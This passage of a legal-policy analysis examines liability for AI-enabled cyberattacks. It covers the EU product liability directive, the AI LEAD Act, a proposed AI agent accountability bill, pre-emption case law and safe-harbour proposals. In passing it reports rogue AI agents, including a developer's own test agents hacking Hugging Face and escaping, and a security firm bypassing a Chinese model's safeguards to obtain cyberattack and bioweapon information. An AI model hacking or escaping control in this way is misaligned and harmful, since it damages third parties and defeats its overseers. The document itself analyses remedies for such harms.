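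| Patient | Injury caused by delayed treatment | Yes |
| Self-employed designer | Damage to a laptop used for work and at home | Yes |
| Self-employed designer | Client files wiped from that laptop | No, because the designer used the data for work |
| Consumer | Family photographs wiped from a computer | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
| Consumer | Copied passport details or stolen money | No, because leaks and purely financial losses do not count |

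The hospital's owner would have to sue under national tort law, without the directive's presumptions. The directive therefore removes none of the obstacles for a company hacked by someone using a model.

A consumer's claim could succeed but would usually be small. If a specialist charged €800 to recover the photographs, the developer would owe €800, plus compensation for distress if national law allows it. A consumer with a free backup would probably get nothing for the data. The 1985 law excluded the first €500 of property damage and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical defective items, but the new directive does neither. If the same defect cost 100,000 people €800 each, their claims would total €80 million, enough to ruin a small developer but not to make Google delay a model.

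The directive does not cover a consumer whose data criminals copied but did not destroy. That consumer might have a claim under data-protection law against whoever failed to keep the data safe, which would often be a bank or shop rather than the model's developer.

### Whether Europe chose the course Sacks recommends

Constantin wrote that in February 2025 Europe reached the same conclusion about liability as Sacks. But the EU had adopted the directive in October 2024. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a different proposal, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew that proposal in October 2025.

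The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and later dropped, was meant to help people bring claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used these rules. It was the only proposal that might have helped a hacked company, though the company would still have had to prove fault and a loss that national law recognised.

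Europe strengthened product liability, as Sacks would presumably want, but it also gave officials powers over models. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, and if a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule, that can help a claimant prove a defect.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would treat every AI system as a product, under a definition broad enough to include a spam filter. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, and reasonably foreseeable misuse would not be a defense.

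Two definitions would help the victims of a cyberattack. "Harm" includes financial injury, which avoids the economic loss rule, and a model's "design" includes its unexpected skills. If a model turned out to be good at hacking, its developer could not easily argue that this skill wasn't part of the design.

The bill would create a right to sue in federal court, but it is inconsistent about who could sue. The definition of a claimant includes corporations, and the main headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. On the most natural reading, neither the hospital's owner nor Hugging Face could sue. An attorney general could seek an order against the developer, but could seek damages only on behalf of individuals. The European directive has the same gap, though Congress could close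 it in the bill by adding a few words.

A patient could sue but would still have to show that the defect was a proximate cause of the injury, which lets the developer blame the hacker. The defect provisions also refer to the time of sale or distribution, so they are poorly suited to an escaped prototype.

**Deployers**, the people or businesses that use an AI system or offer it to others, could usually leave the case if the developer was in court and could pay. They would be liable like a developer if they substantially modified the product or caused harm by deliberately misusing it. They might also have to pay what a developer owed if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Axios asked who should pay when an agent that a business built on an open model harms another company. Under the bill, if an individual sued over such an agent and the court could not reach the model's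 Chinese developer, the business that used it could owe the full amount.

**Contract terms** could not waive a victim's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This ban appears to cover clauses that send disputes to private arbitration. It would help customers much more than people who have no contract with the developer.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raised due-process and fairness concerns about this. Applying the law to past conduct would help existing victims, but it could not make developers more careful about models they had already released.

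In August 2026, PolicyRisk's online tracker *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill only as introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin, who did not seek re-election, will not be in the Senate to reintroduce it.

### The Senate proposals after the attack on Hugging Face

Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, a day after Trump called the AI companies' accord with the White House "morally binding". Hawley wanted something courts could enforce. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

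Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described a bipartisan push at the hearing to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Hawley's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is co-sponsored by Democrat Chris Murphy and would amend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which currently requires proof of intent.

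*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

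Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the standard for developers as "reckless design", which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions. All the leading developers know that their models can hack, so if ordinary carelessness were enough, a jury's view of the safeguards could decide whether an executive had committed a crime.

This bill would help a hacked company more than the AI LEAD Act or the European directive would. Businesses can already sue under the hacking law, and the bill would remove the need to prove that a human intended the attack. The victim would still have to show which precautions were reasonable and that they would have prevented the attack. The hacking law also currently bars claims for negligently designed software, so the sponsors would need to create an exception. If a model only wrote the attack software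 and a criminal ran it, the developer could argue that no AI agent had done the hacking.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and consumer-protection law could already hold AI companies accountable. He still wanted a new statute because, he told Liu, there would otherwise be "a lot of confusing case law". He urged Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. If that rule covered hospitals, the hospital's owner would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but would still have to connect the agent to the attack.

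Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill. It has not become law. The hearing did little to advance it, because Hawley's subcommittee deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and changes to the hacking law normally go through the Judiciary Committee.

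A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The hospital is one such third party, and its main difficulty in states such as New York is showing that the developer owed any duty to a stranger. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* called the proposal draft legislation, so its wording may still change.

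### State laws

States enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, but few affect claims against frontier developers over cyberattacks. The most relevant is AB 316, the California law that LASST cites in its suit over Hugging Face. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't give plaintiffs a new claim.

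SB 243, another California law that took effect in January 2026, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules and recover at least $1,000 per violation. It does not cover hacking. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give victims no right to sue. No state appears to have enacted a law in 2026 that makes frontier developers liable to strangers for cyberattacks.

### Small developers, open-weight models and China

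Critics say wider liability would slow American AI in general. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors reply that companies have been rushing products to market. Durbin and Hawley wrote that "Innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive" in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Durbin told companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly" in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

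That does not answer the objection about small developers. The AI LEAD Act has no revenue or spending threshold, so a start-up would face the same claims as OpenAI. If defending a lawsuit cost $3 million, which OpenAI takes in about every hour, a company with $5 million in annual revenue might have to settle even a weak case. The European directive gives small software makers a little relief, because a larger company that builds their software into its product can agree not to recover damages from them. Victims can still sue the small company directly.

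The rules on open models differ more. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model would probably qualify. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services might not. Some open-weight models also have licences too restrictive to count as open source. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for the model's defects.

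The AI LEAD Act has no open-source exemption. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a modification that changed the product's purpose or use and that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. But people often strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer could hardly claim that this was unexpected. Businesses might also avoid Chinese and other foreign open models if they could end up paying for the developer's mistakes. They would have a reason to buy from a large American company that could pay its own damages. Sacks objects to this kind of advantage for leading developers in an approval process.

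In a letter reported by 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argue that such models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Amodei doubts this. 葉 also reported that Mindgard, a British security company, bypassed the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The companies' letter was about a ban, but heavy liability could have a similar effect on a developer that earns nothing from a model and cannot withdraw it.

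At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were more worried about falling behind China, and Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa made the same objection as Bessent. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The AI LEAD Act would at least apply to Chinese developers too. They would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before they could legally offer their models there. This would make it easier to sue them, but not to collect a judgment.

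## Whether approval and liability replace or reinforce each other

Wider liability would do little for victims if an approval process took away their right to sue. Sacks complained of a process that "supersedes product liability", and American law sometimes works that way. When a federal agency has approved a product, a court may dismiss an injured person's state-law claim because federal law, which overrides state law under the Constitution, bars it. But approval does not always have this effect. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about FDA-approved products, decided a year apart.

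### A catheter and a drug label

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) began when a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery and sued the manufacturer under New York tort law. But the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose on a device any safety "requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal ones. This is express pre-emption, meaning that Congress overrode state law in the text of the statute.

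The Court found that the FDA had imposed federal requirements on this catheter. The agency spends about 1,200 hours on an average review of this kind, and the manufacturer could not change the design afterwards without permission. The Court held that a jury's verdict would impose a different requirement under state law, because having to pay damages for not making a safer catheter would pressure the company to make one. Riegel therefore lost. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal rules, because a state that enforces those rules adds no requirements of its own. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had gone through a much shorter FDA review. The FDA had cleared that pacemaker because it resembled devices already on sale.

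*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method and the drug reached an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not prohibit the method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million.

The federal drug statute has no clause like the one for devices, so Wyeth had to argue for implied pre-emption. Courts find it when a company cannot obey federal and state law at once, or when state law would obstruct Congress's aims. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen a warning before seeking approval, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused. Congress had also known about lawsuits over medicines for decades, yet it had never protected makers of prescription drugs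 as it had protected device makers in 1976.

Congress could therefore settle the matter for AI with one sentence saying whether approval bars liability claims. If it wrote nothing, courts would look at how the approval process worked, and a stricter process might protect developers more. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred claims against makers of generic drugs because they had to copy the original label and could not strengthen it themselves. If an AI law required a new licence for every change to a model, including a new filter, a developer could tell the hospital in the earlier example that federal law had stopped it from adding the filter. That defence would not work under the FRONTIER Act, because developers could ordinarily improve their safeguards without permission, or under a law that only made developers wait 60 days.

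A licence might also defeat the claim that a developer should have held a model back for longer. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a lower court had reasoned that a generic drug maker could obey both federal and state law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this because almost no state law would conflict with federal law if leaving the market counted as compliance.

Even a clause meant to preserve tort claims may not protect all of them. Federal car-safety law provided that meeting a standard did not exempt a carmaker from liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still barred a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several kinds of restraint. If an AI regulator let developers choose between filters and identity checks, a court could similarly bar a claim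 that a developer who chose one should have used the other.

### Compliance as evidence

If a claim survives pre-emption, compliance with regulation still helps the defendant. A jury may usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but still find that the company should have done more, because regulations often set a minimum and can fall behind what a company knows about its own product. Breaking a safety rule hurts a defendant more than obeying one helps, because in many states the violation can itself count as negligence.

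Some states have given compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate. Michigan gave makers of FDA-approved drugs almost complete protection in 1995 and repealed it in 2023.

For AI, the value of this evidence would depend heavily on who checked the developer. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let evaluators certify themselves without meeting any official standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A good plaintiff's lawyer could explain this to a jury, but a developer with a favourable audit would still be better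 off in court than one with none.

### Protection in exchange for oversight

Some proposals would give developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits, if they accepted oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. People could still bring claims under civil-rights and consumer-protection laws.

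Dean Ball, who later that year helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, doubted that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. Private bodies could try different technical standards and compete on cost. They might also compete by being lenient, so he included safeguards against that. He also thought developers could share safety information through these bodies with less antitrust risk.

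His plan would bar the hospital's claim against a certified developer, even if the hospital could prove that a particular safeguard was missing. A company in Hugging Face's position could still sue, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face and no customer was involved.

The plan also depends on the liability it would remove. Suppose joining costs a developer $20 million a year. If the developer expects to pay $60 million a year in claims over misuse, joining saves it money. If it expects to pay only $5 million, because courts usually find that it owes strangers no duty, it has little financial reason to join. A voluntary safe harbour therefore needs fairly strong tort law, which victims of cyberattacks do not yet have.

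California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but it stalled in committee. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from certain claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, as long as the developers publish specified information about their models.

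Illinois's SB 3444 went furthest in shielding frontier developers from liability. A developer would not be liable for an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill appears not to have become law.

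Under SB 3444, a merely careless developer could owe damages for an accident costing $500 million but nothing for one costing $1.5 billion. The developer would qualify for this protection through reports it wrote itself, whereas Ball would require an outside body to check its conduct.

| Rule | Hospital attacked by a criminal using a released model | Company attacked by a developer's own agents during a test |
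|---|---|---|
| Approval with a clause like the one for medical devices | Probably barred, unless the developer broke a federal rule | Probably allowed, because nobody had approved the test version |
| Ball's plan, if the developer has joined | Barred | Allowed |
| SB 3444, if the developer has published its reports | Allowed for a $40 million loss; barred above the threshold unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | The same |
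| Anthropic's leaked bill, as the company describes it | Allowed | Allowed |

Congress has given victims more in return for limiting liability. In 1986 it protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits but created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people without requiring them to prove carelessness. SB 3444 had no such fund, so people injured in a disaster could have had no one to seek compensation from.

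### What federal drafts would displace

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. The Senate defeated the proposal in July 2025 after weeks of intense debate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The proposal included a clause that seemed to preserve civil liability. According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the clause preserved no liability, and the proposal would shield AI companies from accountability under state law.

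Many pre-emption proposals try to address this by exempting "generally applicable" laws. Ordinary negligence law should qualify, since it applies to barges and hospitals as well as AI. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, is harder to fit within the exemption because it applies only to AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) found that earlier cases did little to clarify what the phrase would mean here, and predicted that resolving the question would take years. Meanwhile, a developer could use the uncertainty to bargain for a low settlement.

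The White House published its own framework in March 2026. *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, a post by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the framework would shield AI companies from liability under state and federal law, although it also urged that generally applicable laws cover AI. The framework recommended that states not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If "penalise" includes damages, this would end the hospital's claim. Trump had assigned Sacks, then still his AI czar, to help prepare the framework, which is in tension with Sacks's reliance on product liability six months later.

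A bipartisan House draft in June offered more in return for pre-emption. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The largest developers would have had to undergo licensed audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing the pre-emption. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim reports would still displace frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53 but spare other state laws, including those on child safety.

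### Amodei's position and Anthropic's bill

In his November essay, Amodei rejected giving AI companies immunity in exchange for regulation. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He also thought liability alone was not enough and wanted regulation as well. He argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas.

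On damages, this matches what Anthropic had said about its leaked bill a month earlier. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also defended pre-emption as a common feature of American law, citing the rules for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, but these comparisons are less reassuring. Both sets of rules displace state regulation, but only the nuclear rules generally leave injured people free to sue. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out a $10 million punitive award over plutonium contamination, whereas the device rules defeated Riegel's claims. The bill's exact wording on tort claims would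 therefore matter a great deal.

The draft fits Amodei's November position less well in how it limits state courts and legislatures. According to Hashim, it would have displaced state frontier-safety laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act does not contain the restriction on suspensions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it would probably make a court order against a frontier developer harder to get than it is now. Within a month of the leak, Public Citizen asked a California court for such an order against defendants including Anthropic. The draft could have blocked that suit even if it preserved every claim for damages.

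Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. One reason he gave for including some pre-emption was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because Anthropic had said since 2024 that it would accept pre-emption only in return for a very strong federal standard, and he did not think the draft contained one.

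Amodei also describes liability for negligence, which is narrower than strict liability. He wrote that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. In the hospital example, a developer that paid only for its own fault would owe $10 million if lost revenue counted, while under California's present rule it would owe $34 million. He said he wanted to follow existing law and may only have been summarising it loosely, but a statute that copied his words could reduce what some victims recover today.

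### Lawsuits instead of an agency

Hawley argued for relying on lawsuits at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He told Sam Altman that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress should not instead create a new federal right to sue, open to individuals and class actions. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI under existing laws, but agreed that clearer laws would be good.

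Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who was also testifying, replied that lawsuits could take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. Hawley answered that the threat of litigation was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit. Marcus wanted both lawsuits and regulation, and still did when he republished the exchange in September 2026. By then, in Marcus's view, Hawley had come to champion both too.

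Sacks shared an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale the night before Marcus published his essay. By Marcus's account, Lonsdale attacked regulation and said that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. Another investor, Mark Cuban, asked Sacks whom he trusted to write new liability laws or work out how the current ones apply. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the law needs changing, although he has more faith in liability than most.

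The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, and lawsuits are less vulnerable to it. A company can gain influence nationwide by winning over one agency, but it cannot lobby every jury in the country. It can still lobby the legislatures that decide which cases juries may hear. Gun makers won federal protection from lawsuits that way in 2005, and OpenAI supported SB 3444.

### Liability alongside regulation

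Marcus called regulation or liability a false choice, since aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, made the same point about cars, medicines and financial services. Those industries have government standards, compliance checks, incident investigations and liability, and she did not want to sacrifice any of them in a rush.

Her examples show that approval and liability can coexist. But Congress and the courts have cut back liability in several of these industries, as the airbag and generic-drug cases show, and Congress barred most claims over older light aircraft. Anyone who wants both for AI has to protect liability in the statute and make sure the approval process does not undermine it.

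Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, distrusts any special regime for AI. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argued that the companies' requests for an antitrust exemption, their own regulator and pre-emption of state law would all remove them from ordinary law. She thought technology companies had become used to this after three decades of protection under section 230. She would greatly strengthen existing law, give more people the right to sue, protect whistleblowers better, and then add safety laws. Her position is closer to Marcus's than to Sacks's, since she objects mainly to trading old protections for new ones.

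Teachout also expected much of the restraint on developers to come from investors. In this argument, a company that hides a grave risk can face action from the securities regulator, and one that discloses it will not find investors, so it will not build the product. Anthropic's share sale is a counterexample, because its prospectus listed human extinction among the risks and investors still put in $81 billion.

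David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, argued in Just Security's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. He had written elsewhere that decentralised government is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure", a passage quoted in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI*. Nine days after his November article, Just Security's *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) argued that Congress, not the states, must act.

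Kevin Frazier has applied that argument to liability. He favours a federal moratorium because he thinks differing state rules would burden small developers most and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability consistently. The Institute for Law & AI published a reply saying he underestimated both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. His point about small developers has some merit, but a moratorium would leave victims without a remedy unless Congress provided one. A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep Rubenstein's protection against a captured agency, though developers would still face differing state rules.

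### Where the two help each other and where they clash

Standards can settle disputes over reasonable care. If a regulation had required the filter in the earlier Hand-formula example, a victim could point to the violation instead of arguing over what the filter was worth. The victim would still have to prove that the filter would have prevented the harm.

Lawsuits can address dangers that officials missed. In *Wyeth*, the Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. Teachout gave similar examples involving medicines and cars, and added that such suits had led to new rules on seat belts and labels. Lawsuits also cover harms far below the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, such as the hospital's $40 million loss or a single suicide.

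Regulation can require precautions that would not be worthwhile to a developer facing only damages, such as the $1 billion delay in the earlier example. Liability would still give the developer a reason to add cheap safeguards that no official had thought of. Shavell's model supports using both, and suggests that regulators can then set a lower standard than they would need without liability.

Approval and liability conflict when an agency and a jury disagree about the same design. In *Riegel*, the Court worried that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped. Similarly, an agency might reject an AI filter because it would block too many security teams during real attacks, and a jury that had heard only from one harmed hospital might then hold the developer liable for leaving it out. This is a respectable argument for pre-empting liability claims, but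 only those about safeguards that officials have examined.

Reporting duties can help victims, who may learn from an incident report that a model was involved and what the developer knew. But the fear of lawsuits that can discourage testing may also lead staff to report as little as the law allows. Aviation law partly solves this problem by barring plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, while letting them use the facts its investigators collect. Under a similar rule for AI, evaluators could say frankly why they think an agent escaped, and the victim could still obtain the records of what it did.
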